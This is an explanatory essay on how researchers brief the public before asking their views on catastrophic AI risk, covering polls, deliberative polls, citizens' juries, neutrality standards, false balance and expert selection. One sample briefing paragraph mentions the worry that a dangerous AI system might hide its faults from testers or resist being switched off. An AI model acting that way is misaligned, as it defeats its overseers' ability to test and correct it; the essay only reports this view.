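# Neutral briefings on contested AI risks: choosing the experts, evidence and probabilities shown before people state their preferences

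## Why people are briefed before they are asked about AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or permanently take away people's power to run their own affairs. The wording varies between surveys. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Prominent AI researchers disagree dramatically about how large this chance is, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most other people have had little occasion to form a view.

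A researcher who wants to know what the public would have governments or charities do about AI risk can ask people without preparation or give them a briefing first. The briefing is the information the researcher provides, through text, video, expert talks or answers to questions. The view people state after they have had the information and time to consider it is their informed preference. But the briefing may determine their answers. Briefer bias is a shift in what people say caused by slanted choice of material, framing or delivery.

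### What an unprepared answer records

Asking people for their views without briefing them first also has problems. Fishkin and Luskin wrote in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (2005) that the typical respondent to a typical political question has barely thought about it before the interview. The political scientist Philip Converse called such top-of-the-head answers "nonattitudes".

Some people will give opinions on things that do not exist. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about repealing the "1995 Social Security Reform Act", an invented law, most took no side, but 22 to 25% did, according to Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion*. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986), which reports earlier experiments with three invented issues, attributes much of this to pressure, because the question implies that people ought to have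 a view and the interviewer may not make it easy to reply "don't know". *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public also gave opinions on invented issues. AI risk is more like a real issue that people know little about, such as the USA Patriot Act, an American security law. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* found that reported opinions on the Act varied greatly with simple changes in wording and response options, because uninformed respondents searched the question for cues.

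Polls on AI risk give figures that are hard to reconcile. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) draws on a poll from a few months earlier, in which only 27% of registered voters called human extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI among their top two issues. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned. The samples and dates differ, so wording cannot explain the whole spread. The answers also don't strictly conflict, since a person can worry about something unlikely. But a newspaper could report 73%, 27% or 41% as what Americans think.

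In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending from any cause. Later in the same survey, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, even though the first question already covered that cause. Naming a cause seems to have created concern that people had not reported when asked the general question.

In the same poll, however, added context made little difference to support for a six-month pause in some AI development. YouGov randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% when the question gave no context, 61% when it cited technology leaders who wanted the pause, and 60% when it also cited their critics. Poll answers therefore don't always depend on how much context the question gives. The safer conclusion is that researchers can't tell from a single answer to a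 plain question whether the respondent has a considered view.

### A study to think with

In a hypothetical aid study, a foundation wants to know how people in a low-income country would have it spend aid. It asks 800 adults to each divide $100 between malaria prevention and reducing AI risk. The setting matters because people in poorer countries tend to have heard less about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), just 12% of adults in Kenya have heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 47% in the United States, and fewer than half of Kenyans have heard even a little. Without a briefing, many participants would be dividing money between a disease they know and a risk they have heard little or nothing about.

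The foundation could brief them in three main ways.

#### A survey with an information sheet or video

This is the cheapest design. The researchers write or choose the material, and participants read or watch it alone, then each answer a private questionnaire. Participants often answer beforehand too, so that the researchers can measure change. There is no discussion, and participants usually cannot ask questions.

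Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read a packet of excerpts from three published articles and passed a comprehension test. Four of the packets were neutral and differed in the technology they described and in whether they described it in human terms (a model that "thinks", for example). That difference in language had little or no effect. A fifth packet, read by 97 people, collected warnings about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Its readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong: the data were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they had not, though this ratio does not measure the size of the shift. The result was inconclusive on whether humans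 might lose control of AI, the question nearest to catastrophic risk.

The content of a packet therefore seems to matter more than its tone, at least over a single sitting. The study had no packet arguing that the dangers are exaggerated, so it does not show how far a skeptical briefing would have moved people the other way.

A live talk can replace the briefing sheet. At the Harvard event studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. A moderated conversation and audience questions followed. The audience was surveyed before and after the event. They could question Soares, but his opening talk presented only one side.

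#### A deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Fishkin and Luskin describe the usual sequence:

1. Researchers interview a random sample of the population, then invite the same people to take part.
2. Those who accept receive a document setting out the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with a stake in the issue typically checks it for balance and accuracy.
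3. Participants gather in one place, typically for a weekend, and discuss the issue in small groups. The organisers assign the groups at random, and trained moderators lead them.
4. The groups draw up questions, which panels of competing experts and policymakers answer before the full gathering.
5. Each participant fills in a confidential questionnaire. There is no verdict and no need to agree.

Some deliberative polls add a questionnaire when participants arrive for the weekend. Comparing the first interview with the final questionnaire shows the effect of everything in between, including what people read and discussed at home, while comparing the arrival and final questionnaires shows the effect of the weekend alone (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007, *Deliberative polling*). Many polls also survey a separate random sample that does not deliberate, in case the news has changed everyone's views.

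By 2005, well over half of the policy questions in these polls had shown a statistically significant net change in opinion. In a poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, support for the proposal rose by 16% among participants, and the share who knew a particular rule about dismissing the president rose from 16% to 73%. Participants who knew the most at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the net change in opinion, which is some reason to think that learning caused it.

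In the aid study, this design would yield up to 800 separate divisions of the $100, made in private after public argument. That would be a large study, given that the usual number of participants is 100 to 500 (Bryant and Hall, 2017, *Citizens Jury Literature Review*).

#### A citizens' jury

A citizens' jury is much smaller, usually 12 to 25people whom the organisers select to reflect the community. It starts from a question, called the charge. Witnesses present evidence, and the jurors cross-examine them, discuss the evidence among themselves and then write a joint report. The witnesses do most of the briefing, but whoever picks them also influences what the jurors hear. In a 2016 jury on fracking in Lancashire, England, an oversight panel drawn from interested parties agreed on five witnesses, and each spoke for the same length of time.

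The Jefferson Center, which first ran these juries in the United States in the 1970s, meant them to last four to six days, but they are often shorter. Of 66 health juries in a review that Bryant and Hall cite, two-thirds took only one or two days. The organisers of two-day juries on Scottish wind farms found that breaks and introductions left about eight hours for evidence and deliberation.

A jury of perhaps 20 people in the aid study would give the foundation one recommended split and the reasons for it. That is useful if the foundation wants to know which arguments hold up under questioning, but it is a poor estimate of how opinion divides across a country.

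### The choices inside every briefing

All three designs require someone to make the same seven decisions. The table gives two versions of each decision for the aid study, and an honest researcher might defend either one.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How should the foundation divide $100? | How much malaria money, if any, should move to AI risk? |
| Scope | Extinction and permanent loss of control | Also lost jobs and harm to children |
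| Facts | What AI systems can already do | What no AI system has yet done |
| Experts | AI scientists | AI scientists, health workers and economists |
| Probabilities | A numerical estimate of the risk | A statement that experts disagree |
| Alternatives | Malaria prevention only | Also clean water, schools or cash |
| Order | AI risk first | Malaria first |

Some of the evidence that these choices matter comes from professional persuaders. On scope, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilise people and existential risk had the least. A briefing that combines these risks could raise the sum for "AI risk" without making anyone more worried about catastrophe. On experts, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested an argument that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman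 and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not, so an expert who persuades one part of a sample may not persuade another.

How large a worry looks depends on what it is compared with. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, but AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. Question order may matter less than expected, at least in short surveys. An earlier YouGov poll asked about AI after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The later poll removed that lead-in and made several other changes, and the result was still 46%.

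### Two openings without a false sentence

Here is how the aid study's information sheet might begin:

> In 2023 many of the best-known scientists in artificial intelligence signed a statement that said reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of some leading AI companies have also given warnings. A disaster on that scale would reach every family in this country. Malaria is also serious, and many governments and charities already pay to fight it.

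And here is another beginning:

> Malaria kills young children in this country every year. Bed nets treated with insecticide cost a few dollars each and prevent many of these deaths. Some scientists fear that artificial intelligence could one day destroy humanity. No AI system has done anything like this, experts disagree sharply about the danger, and some say that talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. Nobody knows how much $100 would reduce this danger.

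Neither opening contains a factual error. The 2023 statement is real, and so is the complaint about distraction, which the researcher Tim van Erven makes in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The openings differ in which facts they include. The first leaves out the disagreement among experts, and its remark that others "already pay" for malaria suggests that more money would add little. The second leaves out who signed the statement, and it compares a benefit the reader can picture, a net over a child's bed, with one that nobody can measure. Fact-checking can't resolve these differences, so someone has to decide what a fair selection would be, and people disagree about what "neutral" means here.

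### What the public would think

Fishkin argues for briefing people first because an ordinary poll models what the public is thinking, however little thought it has given the issue, whereas a deliberative poll is meant to show what the same public "would think" after a proper chance to weigh the matter. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call this claim "fundamentally counterfactual". It describes the opinion of a hypothetical public that has read the arguments and discussed them.

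Fishkin and Luskin see this as a strength. Philosophers have long asked what people would choose under better conditions than the actual ones. John Rawls, for example, imagined an "original position" in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Fishkin and Luskin propose to actually create better conditions and observe what people choose. Policymakers and citizens then have some reason to heed the result, as a better cue than an ordinary poll.

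The inference requires that deliberation caused the change in opinion, which a comparison group helps to establish, and that the participants represent the whole public, which is the purpose of random sampling. Even if both conditions hold, the study estimates what the public would say *after the same treatment*, and the briefing is part of that treatment. For example, the foundation might run the aid study twice with faultless samples and find that people give AI risk an average of $35 after the first opening and $10 after the second (these numbers are invented). Each study would correctly measure what the country would think if informed in that way, but the foundation could not use sampling or a comparison group to determine which way of informing people was right.

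A defender can answer that a deliberative poll can recover from an uneven start, because participants go on to question rival experts and hear from people unlike themselves. Some evidence for this comes from a single poll, held before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro. In the weeks at home before the poll's weekend of discussion, supporters and opponents of the euro each learned mostly facts that suited their own side. During the weekend, both groups learned more of the facts they had been avoiding.

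But the Danes had already voted on European questions six times and were comparatively well informed, which Fishkin and Luskin think is why their voting intentions hardly changed. Participants in the aid study would know a lot about malaria and very little about AI, so almost everything they heard about AI risk would come from the organisers or their invited experts. Discussion can rebalance only the considerations that someone in the room knows about. The counterfactual claim is therefore most open to doubt on unfamiliar issues, where a briefing seems most necessary. In 2005 Fishkin and Luskin still counted the effect of the briefing materials among their unanswered questions.

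The options need the same scrutiny as the evidence. Revel and Pénigaud point out that people in a deliberative poll, however well they reflect, still choose from options that someone else set. A participant in the aid study who would rather put the $100 towards a clinic cannot record that preference.

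## What neutral could mean

Both openings of the aid study's information sheet contained no false sentences, so accuracy alone does not make a briefing neutral. People who ask for neutral information tend to mean one of four standards, often without saying which. Three of the four refer to sides. The two broadest sides on AI risk are the risk-concerned account and the skeptical account. The risk-concerned account is that advanced AI carries a substantial chance of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The skeptical account includes any view that this chance is very small, too speculative to act on, or less pressing than other problems.

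| Standard | A briefing meets it when | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Each side gets the same number of words or minutes | A list of the sides |
| Proportional space | Each side's share of the words matches its share of the evidence or of expert support | The list, and a measure of evidence or support |
| Acceptance | Informed people on every side agree that it is fair | Such people, and a rule for what counts as agreement |
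| Invariance | Another competent, fair briefer would get much the same answers | A second briefing, and a margin for "much the same" |

Suppose the sheet has 600 words on AI risk. Equal space would give each of the two accounts 300 words. If 80% of the relevant experts held the skeptical account (an invented figure), proportional space would give it 480 words and the other 120. Dividing the space by strength of evidence could produce a different split from dividing it by expert support, since most experts may share a hunch that has little data behind it.

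Acceptance depends on whether informed readers think the briefing treats their side fairly, even if they disagree with it. Readers need to be informed because someone who doesn't know the best skeptical argument won't notice that it is missing.

A briefing is invariant if the average sum that participants give to AI risk after it is close to the average after a briefing by any other competent, fair person. The researchers decide in advance how far the two averages may differ. If they allow $5, averages of $22 and $25 would pass. The invented averages of $35 and $10 for the two openings would fail, assuming that both writers count as fair.

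### One paragraph, four verdicts

Here is a paragraph that the aid study might use:

> Some scientists think advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. They point out that AI is improving quickly and that nobody can yet guarantee that a very capable system will do what people want. Other scientists think this is too unlikely to affect spending decisions today. They point out that no AI system has done anything like it and that people can test, correct or switch off a faulty system.

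It meets the equal-space standard exactly, with 36 words for each side, but only because the writer counted two sides. Some people think AI's present harms deserve the money more, and others think the danger is real but that $100 would do nothing about it. If the writer counted these views too, each of the four sides would get 18 words.

Proportional space is harder to judge, because "some scientists" and "other scientists" could be any number of people. If a survey found three-quarters of experts on one side, the 72 words should split 54 to 18. But the survey result would depend on whom it counted as an expert, so changing that definition would mean rewriting the paragraph.

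The paragraph would probably fail on acceptance. An informed reader who worries about AI risk would object to the last sentence, because on that view a dangerous system might hide its faults from testers or resist being switched off. A skeptic might dislike "escape" because it makes a computer program sound like a living thing. The writer could add a reply for the first reader, but then the two sides would no longer have equal space. Cutting everything that anyone objects to would leave something like "Scientists disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe", which both sides could accept but which would teach participants very little.

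Nobody can tell whether the paragraph is invariant just by reading it. Another briefer might put the skeptics first or write "cause a catastrophe" instead of "kill everyone", and the researchers would have to test both versions to learn whether the average answer changed. Approval from both sides doesn't settle this, since they might approve two versions that lead people to state very different sums. An invariant briefing might also be unacceptable, because two texts that nobody understood could produce identical answers.

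### What equal space does when experts mostly agree

Most of the evidence against equal space comes from research on news coverage. In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate a climate change denier on the question "Is climate change real?" About 97% of climate scientists accepted that climate change was real, and Read refused to appear. Critics call this false balance, which means giving positions equal space in a way that misleads people about how much evidence or expert support each has.

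Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether accurate figures protect people from false balance. In the main experiment, he analysed answers from 393 Americans who each read one of four statements about economics, with the percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% thought that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel split on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed).

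Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side. On the high-agreement statements, the comments made people think the economists agreed considerably less, and made them less inclined to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the split statements. All participants saw the correct percentages, and those who read the comments knew that Koehler had picked one from each side.

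Koehler also ran experiments with film reviews. In one, participants who saw only the numbers of positive, mixed and negative reviews rated the critics' agreement at 3.63 on average. Those who also read the best and worst review of each film rated it at 2.53, and those who read two middling reviews rated it at 4.48. So a briefing may exaggerate how far experts agree if it quotes two moderate experts, and understate it if it quotes two extreme ones.

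Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. But estimates did not fall among people who afterwards read a statement of where the weight of evidence lay. This is more encouraging than Koehler's result, though the two may be compatible. A statement about the evidence could undo the harm of a contrarian argument and still leave people with a less accurate picture than the figures alone would have.

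Another possible remedy is to invite more people from the better-supported side. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments with 887 participants, mostly students at German universities, who watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease. In some versions three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers, and in others five advocates faced one denier. The researchers found no reliable evidence that outnumbering the deniers reduced their influence. In both experiments that tested it, a short explanation of false balance before the programme protected people's intention to get vaccinated, although the effect was small and may be weaker for people with less education.

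Schmid and colleagues kept the number of arguments the same whether one advocate spoke or five. Their result therefore suggests that extra speakers have little effect, but they did not test extra arguments, which proportional space in a written briefing would usually mean. More words on one side may also mean more repetition. In an experiment described in the Australian National University's *‘Fuel to the fire’*, repetition made both skeptical and science-aligned claims seem truer to participants, even though more than 90% of them endorsed climate science.

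Not every study finds that misleading material has much influence. *Limited effects of exposure to fake news about climate change* reports a preregistered experiment in which fake news casting doubt on climate change had little effect on people's belief in it, their estimates of the scientific consensus or their trust in scientists. However, a fake article differs from a debate between two experts. Many people also have settled views on the climate, whereas most participants in the aid study would have no settled view of AI risk.

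### When experts are divided

Researchers who study false balance know roughly what people should conclude about expert opinion. If 93% of a panel agrees, anyone who comes away thinking the panel is evenly split has been misled. AI risk has no accepted figure to compare people's impressions with, because prominent researchers disagree sharply about the danger and people dispute who counts as an expert.

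The closest comparison to AI risk in these experiments is Koehler's pair of economics statements on which the expert panel divided fairly evenly. Opposing comments did little to change how much agreement people perceived on them. This is some reason to think that giving both sides equal space is less misleading on AI risk than on climate change, but two economics questions are limited evidence. If AI experts turned out to divide 85 to 15, the climate experiments would be more relevant.

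A listener who hears two experts disagree, and can't tell which is better informed, may sensibly suspend judgement. That response is a mistake on climate change but may be right on AI risk, though it doesn't tell a participant how to divide $100. Giving both sides equal space may also steer participants towards a particular answer. One possible explanation Koehler suggests for the results is that seeing two opposed experts draws people towards the midpoint between them. A participant who sees a "substantial chance" in one box and a "very small chance" in another might conclude that extinction is about as likely as not, which many people on both sides would reject.

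Allocating space in proportion to the evidence is difficult because there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. With malaria, health workers can count deaths, and researchers can compare villages with and without bed nets. If the briefer counts only observed events as evidence, the risk-concerned account gets almost no space. This favours the skeptics, because the two sides disagree about whether people should wait for observed events before acting. If the briefer weighs the strength of arguments instead, someone has to judge them, and the people best placed to do that are the experts who disagree.

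The lesson about false balance still applies to particular claims. Few informed people deny that AI systems have become much more capable since 2020, and a briefing that found someone to deny it for the sake of balance would mislead its readers. A sensible rule is to state such points as settled and present two sides only on questions that divide experts. The warning about false balance that worked for Schmid and colleagues is harder to use in a briefing on AI risk, because it would hint that one side has much less support than it appears to have, and the briefer would need evidence for that.

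### The argument that no briefing can be neutral

Some writers on deliberation think no standard could make a briefing neutral, because every briefing presents its subject from some point of view.

Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, calls this point of view the deliberative frame. It includes what the issue is about, what is at stake, which options exist, which aspects stand out and which familiar ideas the material calls to mind. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, draw on Calvert and Warren's 2014 work on framing in deliberation for the point that organisers set the boundaries of a discussion by how they present it, and so influence the opinions people form.

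The argument for impossibility can be set out in five premises:

1. A briefing leaves out almost everything that someone could say about the issue.
2. It describes the rest in particular terms. It may present AI risk as an engineering problem, for example, or as a question of who holds power.
3. These choices affect what people take the issue to be about, and so can affect what they decide.
4. Nobody can make the choices without a point of view, because to call a fact relevant is already to have some idea of what the issue is.
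5. A briefing is neutral only if its choices depend on no point of view.

It follows that no briefing is neutral, even one prepared in good faith. Barisione holds that a frame can determine the outcome of a deliberation even when the procedure looks faultless, the participants notice nothing and the organisers do not want to influence them. *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, which draws on the experience of someone who helped plan a climate deliberation, likewise notes that some decisions about framing are more conscious than others.

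Barisione's main example is Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels in 2007. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% before the event to 42% after. The pensions briefing had a balanced-looking layout, with arguments for and against four approaches in facing columns. But it opened by calling Europe's ageing population a challenge with serious implications for the economy, and its column of "facts" gave only two, both about ageing. Of its 18 arguments, only the last four raised matters such as fairness to people who had worked hard or the strain of physical labour.

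The number of approaches was also arbitrary. One combined higher birth rates, immigration and movement within the EU, and the writers could have split it into two or three. Each would then have had its own columns and looked like a serious option. Giving each approach equal space therefore did not protect against bias, because the organisers had first decided what counted as an approach.

Barisione does not claim to have shown that the frame changed people's minds. People may instead have been persuaded by good arguments for a higher retirement age, and separating the two explanations would take an experiment. So the case demonstrates the first two premises well but offers only suggestive evidence for the third.

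In general, the third premise is true if it means only that framing *can* affect decisions. An argument that needed framing to have a large effect every time would fail. Barisione acknowledges that research leaves the size of framing effects very uncertain, and says they occur only under some conditions. In the study by Hou and colleagues, human-like descriptions of AI made little or no difference, and in the YouGov poll, added context barely changed support for a pause.

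The fourth premise is probably the hardest to dispute, but it doesn't follow that all points of view distort equally. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, calls the neutral selection of experts "an illusion", based partly on observations of six deliberations. Such observations can show that organisers narrowed the discussion, but not that every way of narrowing it would have been equally bad.

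The fifth premise is the weakest because it defines neutrality as having no point of view, which none of the four standards requires. A briefing could present AI risk as an engineering problem and still be invariant if people divided the $100 in much the same way after a fair briefing that presented the risk as a question of power.

### Slant as a matter of degree

A defender of briefings can therefore accept that every description frames its subject, but reply that some descriptions are more slanted than others. Researchers can reduce the slant, disclose it or vary it, though these remedies aren't equally effective.

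A briefing without loaded words can still be slanted by how it frames the issue. Barisione distinguishes a counterargument, which answers a claim within the same frame, from a counterframe, which changes what the issue is about. "The chance of catastrophe is tiny" is a counterargument to the risk-concerned account. "Aid is owed first to people who are dying now" is a counterframe, because someone could accept it whatever the chance of catastrophe. Barisione cites experiments in which people became more tolerant when they saw an issue as a matter of free speech and less tolerant when they saw it as one of public order. The two frames seemed to cancel out when presented together. Barisione recommends asking a wide range of groups how they would describe the issue, then involving them in writing the material. This should catch the frames that somebody thinks to mention, but it can't catch an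 assumption that all the groups share.

Disclosure has a weaker record. Koehler's participants knew how the comments had reached them and still misjudged the experts' agreement. The warning about false balance worked better, but it described a specific error. A note that "the foundation chose these experts" gives participants a reason for caution but no indication of which way to adjust their answers, or how far. Disclosure is probably more useful to people who later read the results.

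Researchers can run a split-briefing test, which randomly assigns participants to defensible briefings with different slants. If one version led to an average of $12 for AI risk and another to $30, the foundation could report both figures and would know that relying on a single average was unsafe. This answers much of the impossibility argument, since nobody has to find the one correct frame. But someone still has to decide which briefings are defensible, and the definition of invariance has the same problem because it refers to a "fair" briefer without saying who is fair. The most practical solution is to require acceptance by informed people on every side, although someone must still decide which sides to include.

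The reply refutes the claim that one briefing is as good as another, but it doesn't establish that there is a single neutral text. Revel and Pénigaud take a similar position on public opinion. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, but they don't consider every account of it arbitrary, because a reasonable one still responds to real changes in what people want.

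### When the question has already excluded an answer

The scope of the question is the hardest case for all four standards. Suppose a government asks a citizens' jury, "How should our country develop AI well?" The jurors could give companies, unions and safety researchers equal time and still never consider whether the country should develop the most advanced systems at all. Petit and Oleart object to this kind of framing in two EU-related citizen panels, one of which was asked what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds".

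Neither a word count nor proportional space would reveal the problem, because the question determines which sides get counted. A second briefer would also miss it if the study let that person rewrite the answers but not the question. Acceptance works better, provided that the organisers consult people who reject the question as well as people who want to answer it. On AI, those who reject the question are a substantial group, since most Americans in the YouGov poll supported a pause.

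Widening the question has drawbacks too. Petit and Oleart concede that some narrowing is inevitable to keep a discussion manageable. Adding "or should we stop?" also makes stopping look like a standard option, just as the pensions briefing gave its four approaches similar standing. And a commissioner, the body that pays for a study and sets its question, may have good reason to ask only about things it can do, which for a charitable foundation would not include halting AI development.

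The aid study involves a smaller version of the same choice. "Reducing AI risk" could mean paying for research into making AI safer, or for campaigns to stop companies from building it. A participant might give $40 to one and nothing to the other. If the briefing describes only the research, the foundation can still learn how people would divide money between that research and malaria prevention. But it could not honestly report that they want AI development to continue, because it never asked them about that.

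## Who chooses the experts and the evidence

Once the foundation behind the aid study has defined a neutral briefing, someone still has to choose the experts who will answer participants' questions and the facts that go on the information sheet. The choice of experts often determines much of the choice of facts, because organisers tend to let the experts decide what to present.

Organisers rarely explain how they chose their experts. Roberts, Salamon and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, reviewed the public reports of 23 British mini-publics on climate change, which together heard from 476 witnesses. A mini-public is a group of ordinary people selected to mirror a population and asked to deliberate, as in deliberative polls, citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies. Nineteen of the reports identify who selected the witnesses,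 usually an oversight panel, but the criteria are unclear. The other four don't describe the selection at all, and none of the 23 clearly explains how the selectors were themselves chosen.

The review relied on published documents, so some of these selections may have been careful but unrecorded. Only 45 of the 476 witnesses appeared at more than one event, so the organisers weren't all relying on the same small group.

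Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, rank the ways of choosing witnesses by how much say participants have, from participants naming their own witnesses at the top to selection by the commissioner at the bottom. The ranking reflects what researchers generally consider fair, not an experiment that compared results. Organisers have tried so few variations that there is little to compare.

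### The commissioner or organiser chooses

In the simplest procedure, the foundation or a firm it hires lists the topics, invites people it knows or approaches well-known institutions, and edits the information sheet itself. This is quick and cheap. It can also draw on staff knowledge, since staff who have funded malaria work for years will know which health economists can explain a cost estimate to a farmer.

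When selection fails, it is usually because the choosers rely on their own contacts, who resemble them. Carson and Schecter, in *Choosing Expert Speakers*, draw on juries that the newDemocracy Foundation has run in Australia. They warn that a decision maker's network may not cover the full range of views, and that the press and public will probably suspect the choice was rigged even when it is balanced. The list of speakers was narrow at a 2007 climate summit in London, which was meant to inform a government bill. According to Roberts and colleagues' 2020 study, the organisers gave a government speaker 20 minutes, and business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia five minutes each. Nobody put an opposing argument to the 152 participants.

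The most detailed accusation of this kind concerns AI and related technology. Petit and Oleart observed the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds, which had 150 members, and a 2024 panel of 60 Belgians on AI, which the Belgian government recruited during its presidency of the EU Council. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped organise both panels, had earlier lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology.

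Petit and Oleart argue that the speakers at both panels leaned towards industry and policy insiders. At the virtual worlds panel, Commission staff gave the most expert input, followed by academics, with company representatives and IT consultants close behind. A director from the carmaker Renault spoke, and the organisers played a three-minute promotional film by the company without inviting a critic to respond. The AI panel heard more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart found no critical experts from trade unions or groups that campaign on data rights and labour.

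They also report that the Belgian organisers thought participants were too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the speakers for the last one to "re-balance" this, although no expert had attacked AI directly. If that is right, it is the most serious of the charges, because the organisers adjusted the evidence after seeing which way opinion was going, whereas a lopsided list might be an accident.

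The study is better evidence of who spoke than of how the speakers affected participants' opinions. Petit and Oleart attended every session of both panels, interviewed organisers and catalogued the experts by affiliation. They acknowledge that their account is partly subjective and that they could follow only the French-speaking working groups at the AI panel. No comparison group heard different speakers. More than a quarter of the virtual worlds panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation and the labour market, and only one mentioned penalties for companies, but participants might have written similar recommendations if they had heard from trade unions. The Belgian participants also did not end up uncritical, since their final texts mention concerns about risk 14 times.

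In an official report that Petit and Oleart quote, the Belgian organisers said they avoided strict definitions because they wanted the first session to be about "what citizens thought or felt when AI was brought up". This reasonably answers the complaint that participants got no briefing at the start, but it does not explain why the speakers changed at the end.

A commissioner that chooses the experts itself can limit bias by listing the viewpoints it will include before inviting anyone, then publishing who was invited and who declined. It should also settle the list of speakers before the first session and add others only when participants ask for them.

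### An independent committee chooses

The commissioner can instead leave the choice to outsiders, such as the advisory committee of a deliberative poll or the oversight panel of a citizens' jury. Such a group works best when its members disagree with one another and know the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

The Scottish wind farm juries of 2013 and 2014 had such a body, but Roberts and colleagues' 2020 study reports that the organisers struggled to recruit witnesses. The board wanted each of the three juries to hear one neutral witness, two in favour of wind farms and two against. The organisers had to approach 25 people to get seven witnesses. Most of those who declined had other commitments, often family ones. One of the seven was a member of the board, because the organisers could find nobody else. None was a woman, although the organisers had invited several. All three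 witnesses in favour worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body.

Jurors found the neutral witness's introductory talk helpful, but some jurors and other witnesses doubted that it was neutral. One witness complained that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of voters studies a ballot measure for the benefit of other voters, had similar disputes over its neutral speakers. Most people who know AI risk well have taken a position on it, so an organiser may do better to drop the "neutral" label and let participants question every speaker equally hard.

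Committees also overlook some kinds of experts. When Australia held a citizens' conference on genetically modified food in 1999, participants asked for an ethicist, which the steering committee had not thought of. Topic experts tend to think of other topic experts, so a committee of AI scientists advising the aid study might easily forget the malaria nurse.

Someone must also appoint the committee, and that choice can itself be biased. In Scotland's Climate Assembly, one group of experts was responsible for identifying witnesses and also influenced the assembly's design, gave evidence and commented on draft recommendations. The 2022 review by Roberts and colleagues describes this overlap as a reason to explain how such people get their roles. A biased choice of that group could have affected every stage.

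In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of committees that advise the federal government to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken this rule because every member was a current or former law enforcement official. The rule can be used against a committee this one-sided, but it doesn't list the viewpoints that a committee on AI would need, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce it at all.

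The obvious remedy is to let rival camps choose some of the committee's members, and to publish every member's name and interests and the reasons they were chosen. Before the main event, the committee should also ask a few participants what they still want to know.

### Two forums paid for by AI companies

Meta had already released AI products when it held a deliberative poll on chatbots in October 2023. It worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people in four countries took part online and considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. A control group of 1,108 people answered the surveys without a briefing or discussions.

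An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts. Chang and colleagues call the committee "distinguished" but do not name its members. NBC News noted in *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* that the study did not name the experts either.

Participants in all four countries finished with a better opinion of AI.

| Country | Thought AI had a positive impact, before | After | Proposals on which participants' views shifted significantly compared with controls' |
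|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 7 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 8 |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 11 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 4 |

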